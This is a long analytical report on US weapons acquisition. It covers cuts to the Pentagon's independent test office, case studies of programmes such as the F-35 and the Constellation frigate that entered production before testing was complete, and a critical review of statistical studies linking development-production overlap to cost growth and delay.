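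The office had 94 employees before the order, 82 of them civilians, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hegseth also ended its contractor support within seven days, although leaders could ask for a review if they needed particular contractors. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most of that would have to come from something other than the 48 job cuts, such as the contractors, because the cuts alone would need to save over $6 million per post.

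Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up fielding but put independent oversight at risk (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, doubted that the office could still meet its legal duties. Its fact sheet, *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, points out that contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise. In October 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the reduction "dangerous" and said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

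GAO later found that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. The office gained a technical director and a team for space and strategic weapons, but it lost many of the civilian staff who assess individual programmes. The finding supports the critics' concern about oversight, though it does not show that a faulty weapon has reached soldiers as a result.

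The director's duties under section 4171 have not changed, so a smaller staff must now approve the test plans and write the reports. If they keep the same standards, reports may take longer and delay full-rate production, which would defeat the purpose of the cuts. They will have less time to check each weapon if they keep to the programmes' schedules.

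## What happened to programmes that committed early?

The F-35 fighter, the DIVAD gun, the Ford-class carrier, the Constellation-class frigate and the US defence against long-range missiles all entered production or service before their design or testing was complete. DIVAD was cancelled, the Constellation class has shrunk to two ships, and the other three programmes continue. All five also had problems that might have arisen even with a later production decision, so a bad outcome alone does not show that a programme should have waited.

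### The F-35: production before flight testing

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. Production started in 2006, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). A prototype first flew that December, but its structure was older and heavier than that of the production design, which did not fly until 2008. When the government began buying the aircraft, nobody had shown that the production design would fly as predicted, that the airframe would last or that the combat software would work.

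Officials went ahead with the F-35 because they trusted their computer models. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, said in 2012 that the department had made "optimistic predictions" and assumed its design tools and simulations were good enough that it would not have to worry about finding problems in flight tests. He called the decision to start production years before the first test flight "acquisition malpractice", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In the same speech, however, he supported continued production at a reasonable rate and described the F-35 as probably an extreme case.

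By October 2017 the US services had bought or contracted for 266 F-35s, according to *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight. This was about 11 per cent of the 2,470 aircraft the Defense Department now plans to buy, and realistic combat testing of the first fully capable version had not begun. Under the plans of the time, nearly 800 aircraft, almost a third of the fleet, would be in service or in the factory before the tests ended. All of this counted as low-rate production, although Lockheed Martin expected to build more than 90 aircraft in 2018.

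Durability tests, which simulate long use, later revealed many faults. Some parts cracked or corroded early, came loose, or needed replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Lockheed Martin has delivered every batch of aircraft with major departures from the contract specification. GAO counted 830 different departures, 475 of which were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Programme officials attribute these departures largely to the deliberate choice to develop and produce the aircraft at the same time, which is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic. The officials said most of the open departures were low risk but could not give GAO data to support this.

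The programme can close a case while some aircraft still have the fault. It does so once Lockheed Martin has changed the production line and started to fix the aircraft already delivered, or when the programme accepts the fault in return for something else, such as a lower price.

The estimated cost of acquiring the F-35 rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023, including inflation. The original development programme ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, and the US Department of Defense approved full-rate production that month. The factory had been building the aircraft for about 18 years by then, so the decision came too late to limit production much.

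### The early jets and the repair bill

Faults in a finished aircraft have to be fixed at a maintenance depot. POGO reported that the Air Force's budget request for fiscal 2018 listed 213 changes, including work on landing gear, ejection seats and bulkheads. Some aircraft would have to return to the depot several times before they reached the full combat standard.

In 2016, according to POGO, GAO put the cost of retrofits at about $1.8 billion. That was less than half of one per cent of the programme's total development and procurement cost, which POGO gives as $406.5 billion at the time. Known problems accounted for $1.4 billion of the estimate, and the other $386 million was an allowance for problems that nobody had yet identified.

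POGO expected the estimate to grow as testers found more faults, but it is hard to tell whether it did. In June 2025 the programme asked for over $283 million, partly to correct some of the defects. GAO found that the details of the faults were in hundreds of separate documents, and that the programme's database did not record what the repairs would cost or how long they would take. As a result, the programme could no longer say what the 475 open cases would cost in total.

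In 2017 the head of the programme, Vice Admiral Mat Winter, said his office was considering leaving 108 early Air Force jets as they were, because paying to upgrade them would threaten plans to buy new aircraft faster. The jets had limited combat ability because they ran early software. The Marine Corps had declared aircraft operational with an early version of the software in 2015, although the Pentagon's test office warned repeatedly that their pilots would have to avoid threats and get help from other forces.

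POGO calculated that the 108 jets had cost $21.4 billion, including engines and support equipment. Adding the early Navy and Marine Corps jets brought the total to $39.4 billion for about 189 aircraft. The programme office replied that it knew of no option under consideration to leave the jets permanently as they were, and that its own analysis favoured upgrading them to the fully capable version. Grazier pointed out in *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report* that Congress would still have to authorise the money.

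The critics' totals and the official estimate measure different things. The $39.4 billion is what the government paid for the aircraft. It would equal the loss only if the jets were never upgraded and were worthless without the upgrades, but even unimproved jets can train pilots. The $1.8 billion is the cost of repairs, and it doesn't count the months that squadrons go without jets that are in the depot. Although the repairs were a small share of the total, they put the upgrade of 108 jets in doubt because the money was due within a few annual budgets, when the Air Force wanted it for new aircraft.

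### Building jets ahead of their upgrade

The programme overlapped development and production again when it modernised the aircraft. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion set of hardware and software with a faster processor and more memory. Many of the new weapons, sensors and other improvements in a larger package called Block 4 depend on it. The new processor's design was immature, so its supplier delivered fewer units than planned, late and with quality problems. The software was also unstable. Test pilots found that it did not start up reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays had problems on the ground and in flight.

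Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s for a year, until July 2024. Lockheed Martin kept building them, and the finished jets piled up at its sites. Officials decided that leaving potentially more than 100 fighters parked there was too risky, so they began to accept jets that could be used only for training and withheld about $5 million of the payment for each. By May 2025 they had accepted 174. GAO concluded that the decision to keep planning for high production rates before TR-3 was ready had contributed to this outcome.

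Lockheed Martin told Defense One that it had completed all the design, building and testing its TR-3 contract required. It may have met the contract, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* said in June 2026 that the newer jets still could not fly in combat.

The services have lost both time and capability because of the delay. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before. In 2018 the programme had promised 66 Block 4 improvements by 2026. It now expects to deliver a smaller set by 2031 at the earliest, and some of the rest will wait for a later effort that it has not yet defined. The estimated cost of Block 4 had grown from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and officials had not updated the estimate when GAO reported in 2025.

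Deliveries were also late for reasons other than the upgrade. In February 2025 the final stage of the production line was short of more than 4,000 parts, and only about 40 per cent of these shortages involved TR-3 hardware. A flap on the front of the wing, which Lockheed Martin makes itself, had been delaying production since 2023.

Readiness has fallen too. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that US F-35s could perform all their missions dropped from 38 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to the new jets with unfinished software, but corrosion and a shortage of spare parts also contributed.

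The public can no longer follow F-35 production as closely. GAO finished its next annual production review in June 2026, but the department decided that it contained controlled unclassified information, a label that restricts distribution without making a document secret. Congress's four defence committees received the review, but the public can see only its title. *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that this had not happened in more than 20 years. Britain also flies the F-35, but its defence ministry had not seen the review by September, according to a minister's written answer cited in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026).

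### DIVAD: proven parts, unproven combination

The US Army wanted DIVAD to protect its tanks from aircraft and helicopters. To save time, the contractor built it from existing parts, mounting two 40-millimetre guns and a radar derived from a fighter jet's on an old tank chassis. Nobody had shown that the combination could pick out a low-flying helicopter from the ground behind it and hit it.

The Army had bought 146 of a planned 618 guns when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985. Operational tests that year had not convinced him that the gun was enough of an improvement to justify the further cost. The department had spent about $1.8 billion by then, and the tank units still had no replacement for their older air defence guns.

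The threat had also changed. Soviet helicopters were getting missiles with a longer range than the gun, so a DIVAD that met its specification might still have failed to protect the tanks. If the Army had tested first, it would still have lost the development money, but it would not have paid for 146 guns it could not use. Weinberger could still save the cost of the 472 that the factory had not yet built.

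### The Ford-class carrier: new systems on an unfinished design

The Navy designed the Ford class to launch more aircraft with a smaller crew than its older Nimitz-class carriers. The plan depended on new systems for propulsion and for launching and landing aircraft. The Navy began to build the lead ship before completing its design, and some of the technologies it installed were immature. GAO considered the programme's original case weak because it included an unrealistic cost estimate based on unproven technologies.

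The Navy went ahead with three more carriers before the lead ship had finished its tests. The second began sea trials in January 2026, the third is under construction and the Navy planned to lay the keel of the fourth in 2026. The latest plan adds two more, for delivery in 2039 and 2043. The lead ship entered the fleet in 2017, but its initial operational testing is now due to end in February 2028, almost three years after the date planned a year ago. Programme officials say the extra time will allow a key test of whether the ship can launch and land aircraft rapidly, a capability that was one of the main reasons for the new design. GAO warns that if the test reveals a flaw, the Navy may have to make costly repairs to carriers already in operation.

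By 2021 the lead ship had cost over $2 billion more than planned and was years late. The second ship's cost has risen by more than $1.5 billion since then. In the past year its delivery has slipped by almost two years, to March 2027, because of trouble with an elevator subsystem and a landing subsystem. The Navy changed its design during construction, partly because officials had installed technologies that needed more development.

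The programme's average cost per ship still fell in GAO's 2026 assessment, because the Navy had added the two later ships to the total and averaged the cost across six. The costs of three ships already in development had risen.

The lead ship works, and in June 2025 it began its second deployment, during which it operated under the US commands for Europe and for Latin America. But the Navy lacks evidence that the carrier can operate aircraft at the rate that helped to justify its price. *US Navy is reviewing cost of future Ford-class carriers* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Navy has begun to ask whether the ships are worth the money and is looking at how much better they are than the Nimitz class.

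The Navy could not have built a carrier only for trials, but it could have proved more of the individual systems beforehand, as it did with the Virginia class's periscope.

### The Constellation frigate: construction before the design was done

The Navy based the Constellation class on a frigate that the Italian navy already operated, which seemed more cautious than designing a new warship. In April 2020 the Navy awarded the shipbuilder Fincantieri Marinette Marine a contract for the detailed design and construction of the lead ship, with options for up to nine more. But the modifications to the Italian design were unproven, and the Navy's performance and technical requirements demanded far more of them than officials had expected.

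Construction started in 2022, and the Navy eventually contracted for six of a planned 20 ships. In September 2025, more than three years into construction, the functional design was only 87 per cent complete. The functional design shows how systems such as power and piping run through the ship, so a late change can affect steel that workers have already cut.

The problems came to light in design work and weight estimates, before any frigate had been finished. In July 2025 the shipbuilder reported that the ship was more than 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated. The Navy and the builder considered raising the displacement limit by 7.5 per cent, to 8,400 metric tons, which would probably have affected the ship's speed, range and buoyancy. They also considered ways to reduce weight, including removing backup systems, leaving primer off steel plating and reducing firefighting capacity.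 Adopting all the weight reductions would have raised costs and delayed construction further.

In November 2025 the Navy ended work on four of the six ships and cut the whole programme from 20 frigates to two. It is considering cancelling those two as well, and in March 2026 it told the builder to pause material orders for them. Officials also plan to spend $2 billion to find other work for the shipyard and to train and keep its workers. The early commitment may therefore keep costing money even if the Navy never receives a frigate.

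The Navy described the cut as a strategic shift and said it needed to deliver ships faster. GAO called it "a predictable outcome" of a flawed acquisition strategy. Both can be partly true, because a navy is more likely to change its strategy when a ship is late and overweight. The programme office told GAO that it had validated the maturity of the design in May 2025 and its readiness to increase production in June. By the office's own figures, the functional design was still incomplete three months later, so a successful review was weak evidence that the ship was ready to build.

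The Navy has chosen a design based on a Coast Guard cutter for the replacement, FF(X). Schuler (2026), in *Navy Awards HII $283 Million Contract to Kick Off FF(X) Frigate Construction*, notes that the builder has already delivered ten of the cutters. The contract lets the builder start cutting and shaping material while design work continues, and the Navy wants to launch the first ship by 2028. The Constellation also started from a proven ship, so the cutter's record will help only if the Navy makes few changes to the design. Officials say that the hull and the systems that run through it will stay the same, and that they have matched the requirements to a less demanding mission.

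### Missile defence: in service before realistic tests

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is the US system for destroying long-range missiles in flight. A rocket carries a device called a kill vehicle into space, where it has to steer itself into the incoming warhead. By 2002 the developers had hit several targets, but only in carefully arranged tests that used a substitute for the planned rocket.

In this case the pressure came from a perceived threat. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and officials feared that its missiles could soon reach the United States. In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the first interceptors into service by 2004. Six days before his announcement, a test had failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

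The Missile Defense Agency lowered the first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors did not leave the ground. The agency did not hit a target with the type of interceptor it had deployed until September 2006, two years after deployment began.

The agency then fielded an improved kill vehicle before testing it in flight. Both of the vehicle's tests in 2010 failed, and the second exposed a design problem in interceptors the agency had already built. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of proving the vehicle in flight had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. The vehicle first hit a target in June 2014.

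The presidential deadline left little room to require the usual evidence before production, and the department had exempted the agency from many normal acquisition rules. Hitting a warhead in space is hard enough that some tests would have failed on any schedule. Supporters could argue that an unreliable interceptor was better than none in 2004. Whether that is right depends on how likely an attack was and whether a defence that might miss would have deterred an enemy, which flight tests cannot show. The case for speed is much weaker for the improved kill vehicle, because the United States already had interceptors in silos by then.

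### Which harms came from producing early?

One way to separate the causes of the harm is to imagine that each programme had kept the same requirements, budget and engineers but delayed production or deployment until the evidence was available. The delay would have prevented only some of the harm.

| Programme | Harm that waiting would probably have reduced | Harm with another main cause |
|---|---|---|
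| F-35 | Retrofits to early jets; new jets that could only train pilots | Engine wear from underestimated cooling needs; parts shortages |
| DIVAD | Money spent on 146 guns | Helicopter missiles that outranged the gun |
| Ford class | Design changes to ships under construction | A cost estimate that was too low from the start |
| Constellation | Money spent on ships the Navy then cancelled | Requirements that the Italian design could not meet without major changes |
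| Missile defence | Design faults in interceptors already built | The difficulty of hitting a warhead in space |

The F-35's estimated cost rose by $163 billion between 2001 and 2012, and procurement accounted for $139 billion of that. The services had bought only a small part of the fleet by then, so most of the increase was in the forecast cost of aircraft not yet built, which repairs to early jets cannot explain. GAO blamed the programme's cost growth on both a lack of knowledge and the overlap between development and production. The overlap may have raised the forecast in other ways, since design changes disrupt a working factory, but the 2001 estimate was probably too low regardless of when production began.

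The engine is a clearer case of a poor forecast. New equipment on the F-35 needs more power and cooling than the programme projected. The engine works harder to supply both and wears out sooner. Officials expect this to add $38 billion to the cost of owning the fleet, about 21 times the 2016 estimate for retrofits. The programme identified the problem in 2008, when production had barely begun, but its effort to modernise the engine is still at an early stage. A later production decision would have helped only if officials had used the time to redesign the engine.

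Changing plans can damage a programme even when the technology works. The Navy originally intended its Zumwalt-class destroyers mainly to attack targets on land, then made striking ships their main job, and is now fitting them with hypersonic missiles. The first live firing from the lead ship is due in 2027, about two years later than planned. The Navy could not have learned from more testing of the original design that it would later want a different ship.

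US shipyards are also late with familiar designs. The Navy has taken delivery of 76 Arleigh Burke-class destroyers over several decades, yet some ships of the latest version are up to 55 months behind schedule. The builders blame supplier problems, frequent design changes and low wages that make hiring hard. The Ford and Constellation programmes would probably have faced some of the same delays even with finished designs.

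These causes also make each other worse. A low estimate makes an early order look affordable, and the order then makes a bad requirement expensive to correct. The Constellation's requirements would have caused trouble on any schedule. But if the Navy had finished the design before starting construction, it would have discovered the extra weight while it could still relax the requirements or choose another ship without paying for half-built frigates.

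How much of the damage early production caused is a matter of judgement, because nobody has run the same programme twice with different production dates. These five programmes are also well known largely because they ran into trouble. Programmes that committed early and did well attract fewer audits and headlines, so these five may make early commitment look more dangerous than it is on average.

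## Do early commitments raise cost and delay across many programmes?

Analysts have compared groups of US programmes to see whether those that overlapped development and production, or skipped early checks, ended up costlier or later than the rest. The results are mixed. Overlap on its own predicts cost growth poorly and delay hardly at all, but programmes that finished certain design work early have tended to do better. The samples are small, with 14 to 28 programmes in the studies that published their methods.

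### Does overlap predict cost growth?

Glass compared 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces. He scored each one on the share of initial operational testing that was still to come when officials approved production. He then compared its cost with the original estimate:

G = (C − Q − E) ÷ B × 100

where C is the current cost estimate, B is the baseline estimate, Q is the change in cost from buying a different number, and E is the change from economic conditions. A score of 100 means no growth, and a score of 250 means that the weapon cost two and a half times what the programme had planned.

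The table gives his averages for each group, plus a recalculation of the high group without its most extreme member, the Copperhead artillery shell.

| Overlap | Programmes | Average overlap (%) | Unit cost (% of baseline) | Delay (% of planned programme length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79 | 288 | 50 |
| High, without Copperhead | 3 | 83 | 208 | 38 |
| Medium | 5 | 45 | 233 | 71 |
| Low | 5 | 15 | 193 | 59 |

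Cost growth rises steadily with overlap only if Copperhead is included. Copperhead reached 527 per cent of its baseline cost, and without it the high-overlap group has lower cost growth than the medium group. The CH-47 helicopter had the same overlap as Copperhead, 67 per cent, but its cost reached only 141 per cent of the baseline, the third-lowest figure of the 14 programmes.

Glass also calculated the correlation between overlap and cost growth. It was 0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives about 0.14, so overlap accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in cost growth between these programmes. This result depends less on Copperhead than the group averages do, since the correlation is still 0.33 without it. But with only 14 programmes, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance,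 so one this weak could easily be due to chance.

The cost figures also have flaws. Glass did not convert them from current dollars to a common price level. His formula subtracts the changes that programmes attributed to the economy, which should remove part of the effect of inflation, but the percentages are still more reliable for comparing programmes than for judging how much any weapon's real cost rose. He also could not separate engineering changes needed to make a weapon work from improvements that officials ordered later, which have little to do with producing too early.

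An older and larger review, by the Defense Science Board in 1977, covered 62 programmes from 1940 onwards and reported no correlation between overlap and meeting goals for cost, schedule or performance. The board favoured more overlap, and it did not present the detailed data and definitions that Glass would have needed to check its result against his own.

*Design Build Concurrency* (Birchler, Groo and Christle, 2009), a study by the research organisation CNA for a Navy budget official, measures overlap as the share of a programme's development funding that falls in years when it is also buying weapons. If a programme plans to spend $2 billion on development, $500 million of it in production years, its planned overlap is about 25 per cent. The study excludes the last 5 per cent of development money, which often pays for later updates. Planned overlap comes from a programme's first cost report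 to Congress and actual overlap from its latest one. Unplanned overlap is the difference between the two.

They also had to correct for changes in the size of the order. Factories usually get cheaper with practice, so a programme that cuts its order loses its cheapest units, and its average cost rises even if nothing has gone wrong. Cost analysts describe this with a learning curve:

cost of the Nth unit = T × N^b

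where T is roughly the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number that sets how fast costs fall. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 10 per cent, the tenth unit costs 90 per cent as much as the fifth, and the twentieth costs 81 per cent as much. Birchler and colleagues fitted such a curve to most of the original estimates and used it to work out what each programme should have cost for the number it eventually bought. They started with 43 programmes and had usable data for 28.

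Their interviews with acquisition officials suggested a U-shaped relationship, in which too little overlap would lengthen a programme and add cost, and too much would let design faults reach the factory. They found no reliable U-shape for planned, actual or unplanned overlap, in either procurement or development costs. The best fit, between planned overlap and procurement cost growth, explained about 14 per cent of the variation after adjusting for the model's complexity. Without one outlier, the Army's SADARM munition, the figure fell to 2 per cent. A more flexible curve did not help much. For a programme with 20 per cent planned overlap, it gave a range of procurement cost growth from 50 per cent to more than 100 per cent, too wide to help an official decide when to start production.

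In one comparison, programmes with less planned overlap even had higher procurement cost growth, averaging about 110 per cent when overlap was below 30 per cent and about 50 per cent when it was above. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the 30 per cent dividing line after looking at the data and left out SADARM. If analysts pick the dividing line where two groups look most different, a chance difference can easily pass a significance test. None of the researchers' other comparisons showed the same pattern. This result does not establish that overlap saves money, but it fits poorly with the claim that overlap generally does great harm.

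There was also slight evidence that procurement costs grew more when actual overlap differed a little from the plan. If the effect is real, unexpected overlap may matter more than overlap managers have prepared for. The cause could also run the other way, because a programme whose development goes badly has to keep paying for it after production has begun, which increases its actual overlap.

### Does overlap predict delay?

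Glass measured delay as the number of months by which initial operational capability slipped, divided by the number originally planned between the start of full-scale development and initial operational capability. Copperhead was 41 months late on a plan of about 49 months, a delay of 84 per cent.

He found almost no relationship between overlap and delay. The medium group slipped most, and the CH-53 helicopter had the longest delay, 139 per cent, with no overlap. The UH-60 helicopter was only 1 per cent late, although half its initial operational testing remained when production was approved. Glass reported a correlation of 0.12, but the figures in his table give −0.12, meaning that programmes with more overlap slipped slightly less. Either way, overlap accounts for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation.

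This is a limited test of overlap because it compares each programme with its own plan, which overlap is meant to shorten. Suppose one programme overlaps development and production, plans to take six years and takes eight. Another finishes testing first, plans to take nine years and takes nine. The first finishes 33 per cent late and the second finishes on time, but soldiers get the first weapon a year earlier. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that overlap gets weapons to soldiers sooner, since a shorter plan with the same percentage delay still ends earlier. It could also mean that overlapping programmes were simpler and would have been quick anyway.

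### Does early knowledge predict better results?

GAO checks whether programmes have specific evidence at its three knowledge points, rather than measuring overlap. In 2018 it took eight practices associated with these points and, for each one, compared the results of programmes that had completed it with the results of those that had not.

Three of the eight practices stood out in that first analysis, which covered 15 programmes. One was to show, before development started, that all critical technologies worked in a relevant environment, roughly level 6 on the readiness scale. Another was to hold the preliminary design review before development started. At this review, engineers and officials check that the basic design can meet the requirements and is ready for detailed work. The third was to release at least 90 per cent of the design drawings by the critical design review. GAO reported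 that programmes that completed some or all of these three practices had cost increases 56 to 63 percentage points lower than other programmes.

The following year GAO repeated the analysis with 17 programmes and published the averages. Programmes that held the preliminary design review before development came in 0.5 per cent below their estimated cost, and their schedules grew by 33.5 per cent. In programmes that did not, costs rose by 65.6 per cent and schedules grew by 80.5 per cent. The gap was smaller for technology maturity. Costs fell by 5.4 per cent and schedules grew by 21.5 per cent in programmes whose technologies were at least approaching maturity. In the others, costs rose by 24.0 per cent and schedules grew by 42.8 per cent.

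The 2019 test did not confirm the result for drawings. GAO still named all three practices in the report's summary, where it described the two years' findings together. Someone who read only the summary would think the second test supported the first more fully than it did.

GAO expanded its analysis to 21 programmes in *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) and to 24 in 2021, and the list of significant practices changed again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much less costs and schedules grew in programmes that completed each practice.

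| Practice | 2018 (15 programmes) | 2019 (17) | 2020 (21) | 2021 (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical technologies work in a relevant environment before development | Significant | Cost 29.4, schedule 21.3 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Preliminary design review before development | Significant | Cost 66.1, schedule 47.0 | Cost 46.7, schedule 34.7 | Cost 43.3, schedule 34.1 |
| 90 per cent of drawings by critical design review | Significant | Not confirmed | Cost 50.6, schedule 40.0 | Cost 53.3, schedule 50.3 |
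| Test of an integrated prototype of the whole system | Not listed | Not listed | Schedule 29.9 only | Cost 29.1, schedule 30.2 |

The 2020 and 2021 figures are for cost per unit, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Only the early design review was significant in all four years. In 2022 GAO again reported that programmes with certain kinds of knowledge at key points had better results.

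These gaps are large, and they are more consistent than anything in the studies of overlap. But the four analyses are not independent, since each sample was only two to four programmes bigger than the one before and presumably contained mostly the same weapons. GAO also accepted a fairly high risk of false alarms. At the 90 per cent confidence level it used in 2019 and 2020, a practice that makes no difference has a one in ten chance of looking significant. Testing eight practices against both cost and schedule would therefore produce one or two false alarms on average if none of them made a difference. GAO found more significant results than that, four in 2019 and five in 2020, but the tests are related. A well-run programme is likely to complete several of the practices and to do well on both cost and schedule, so a single difference in management could produce several significant results.

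GAO had recommended these practices for years before it tested them, and it relied partly on questionnaires that the programme offices filled in. Its reports also contain exceptions. In 2019, twelve programmes had skipped other formal system reviews before development. Costs grew by more than 55 per cent in three of them, but two others cost less than first estimated, the Army's JLTV truck by 5 per cent and the Air Force's KC-46 tanker by 16 per cent.

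Technology maturity is the hardest result to interpret because it was significant in the first two analyses and missing from the next two. The certification law then in force required level 6 before development, which may have meant that fewer and fewer programmes fell short, leaving GAO with few to compare with those that met the standard. In its 2021 survey, 22 programmes had met it and nine had not. Alternatively, a few unusual programmes may have produced the early results, and the samples are too small to show which explanation is right.

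Level 7, the standard that GAO recommended in 1999, has even less statistical support. It is not among the significant practices in any of the four years, probably because so few programmes reach it. Of the 38 programmes that had started development before the 2019 assessment, three had all their critical technologies at level 7 and 30 did not. The argument for level 7 over level 6 therefore still depends on individual cases and engineering judgement.

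The significant practices all concern the start of development or the critical design review, which normally come years before the production decision. GAO also looked at three production practices. Hardly any programme completes the first, bringing key manufacturing processes into statistical control, and in the 2021 survey none of the 16 programmes for which it was relevant had done so. More programmes complete the other two, trying out critical processes on a pilot production line and testing a production-representative prototype, but neither has been found significant. Their effect may be small, or the sample may be too small to reveal it. Only one of 15 programmes in the 2019 report, the Navy's Infrared Search and Track sensor, completed all three. Its cost hardly changed, but one programme is too few to show that the practices made the difference.

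GAO's figures therefore support gates on product development and design better than they support a gate on production in quantity. A programme could pass every test in the table and still order hundreds of weapons before operational testing.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what overlap means. A fighter programme could finish all its operational testing before the first production order, then spend heavily for ten years on developing a better radar while the factory builds the original version. Glass's measure would give it a score of zero, but the funding measure would give it a high score even though production waited for testing. The funding measure can also miss overlap. If a ship depends on a radar that another programme is still developing, the radar's development money is not in the ship's budget. Birchler and colleagues acknowledged both problems, but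 a measure like Glass's requires the start and end dates of operational tests, which they could not get for all their programmes.

Both studies also treat all unfinished work alike. Building a ship's mast is risky if engineers haven't settled the antennas that go on it, but not if only a few engine-room components are unfinished. A single percentage for the whole programme doesn't show which work is unfinished.

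Most of the programmes that went worst are missing from these studies. Glass included only weapons that had reached the armed forces, so DIVAD is not among his 14. The CNA study required initial operational capability, and GAO required programmes to have started production. GAO also left out ships, including the Ford and Constellation classes. Birchler and colleagues warned that if overlap contributes to cancellations, their results make it look safer than it is. But programmes that waited can be cancelled too, sometimes because an early test revealed a flaw before the government had spent much on production. The studies also leave out these cancellations, which are cases of a gate working as intended.

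The circumstances that lead programmes to accept overlap can also affect cost and delay directly. The officials whom Birchler and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for accepting it, including an urgent military need and the risk that parts would go out of production during a long wait. An urgent programme may also take other shortcuts, such as skipping design reviews or accepting a rushed cost estimate, and anyone relying on a simple correlation would attribute the resulting damage to overlap. Other managers may choose overlap because the technology is familiar and they expect few surprises. That would make overlap look safer than it would be for a more ambitious weapon, and it could explain why programmes with little planned overlap did worse in the CNA study.

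Budget cuts could also make cost growth and overlap change together without either causing the other. If Congress or the department cuts annual funding, a programme may have to spread development and production over more years. The factory's fixed costs are then divided among fewer weapons a year, which raises the cost of each, and the overlap between development and production funding can change as well.

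Finally, a programme's measured cost growth depends on when it sets its baseline. GAO generally uses the estimate made at the start of development. Suppose two programmes each eventually cost $12 billion. One sets its baseline at $8 billion and then holds its preliminary design review, which reveals $3 billion of extra work. Its cost growth is 50 per cent. The other holds the review first, finds the same extra work and sets its baseline at $11 billion, so its growth is only 9 per cent. The second programme looks far better in GAO's comparison, even though both cost the same.

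The early review is still useful in this example, because officials who know that a weapon will cost $11 billion can decide not to buy it, or to buy fewer, before signing the development contract. But that is a benefit of better forecasting, and GAO's figures do not show how much of the gap comes from better forecasts and how much from cheaper weapons.

### What a better test would need

Researchers would have to choose programmes at the start of development and follow all of them to the end, including those the government later cancels. For the cancelled ones, they would count what the government spent and how many unusable weapons it bought. The comparison would then include DIVAD again, along with programmes that the government stopped in time because of a failed test.

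Overlap would be easier to interpret if researchers measured the share of planned weapons ordered before operational testing was complete. They would also need to record retrofit costs separately, because those costs are the harm most directly connected with producing early. Existing records, such as the F-35 programme's, do not always allow this.

The outcomes should include total cost per usable weapon and the time from a fixed starting point to a working weapon, as well as slippage against the programme's own plan. Initial operational capability is a poor end point for measuring time, because a programme can appear to be on schedule by declaring an untested weapon ready. In 2019 GAO reported that programmes apply no consistent standard when they declare it, and that some do so after only part of initial operational testing, or none.

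The sample would also have to be larger. If the true correlation between overlap and cost growth is about 0.38, as in Glass's data, researchers would need around 50 programmes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level. The department's portfolio had 82 major programmes when GAO assessed it in 2019, so a sample of 50 is feasible, but only if researchers collect comparable records over many years. They would need more than 50 to account for differences in urgency, technical difficulty, type of weapon and funding.

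Glass proposed a way to supply the missing comparison. The department would prepare a second plan, with as little overlap as possible, for each of its most important highly concurrent programmes, and update it as engineers learned more about the weapon. Analysts could then compare the programme's actual cost and delivery date with the probable cost and date under the slower plan. The second plan would still be an estimate, and its writers might favour the schedule they had already chosen, so it would be better for an independent office to write it.

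Rule changes offer another way to test whether early commitments raise cost and delay. When Congress or the department tightens or loosens the conditions for production, some programmes have to change their schedules for reasons largely unrelated to their own technical risk. Researchers could compare similar weapons that reached the production decision shortly before and shortly after such a change. They would have to account for other changes at the time, because US policy on overlap has often shifted together with budgets and perceived threats.

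## When does committing early pay?

To decide whether to order a particular weapon early, an official needs to know what an early order would gain, what repairs might cost and how likely the remaining tests are to reveal a flaw. Averages across many programmes don't provide this information for a single weapon. Programmes that ordered early and did well give some idea of when the gain is large or the risk is small.

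### Four programmes cited as successes

Glass lists the Polaris, Minuteman and Pershing I nuclear missiles and the F-5E fighter as examples of successful overlap. In 1956 the Navy began developing Polaris, which submarines could launch while submerged, and it sent the first submarine armed with it on patrol in November 1960. The Air Force got permission to develop Minuteman, a land-based missile, in February 1958 and had the first ones ready to fire in late 1962. Pershing I was a mobile missile for the Army. The F-5E was an improved version of a light fighter that Northrop already built.

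The three missiles were urgent because US officials feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead in nuclear weapons. The F-5E fighter was less urgent, but its engineers already knew the basic aircraft well. Early commitment therefore seems to have worked for the missiles because early delivery had a large benefit, and for the F-5E because the risk of serious flaws was small.

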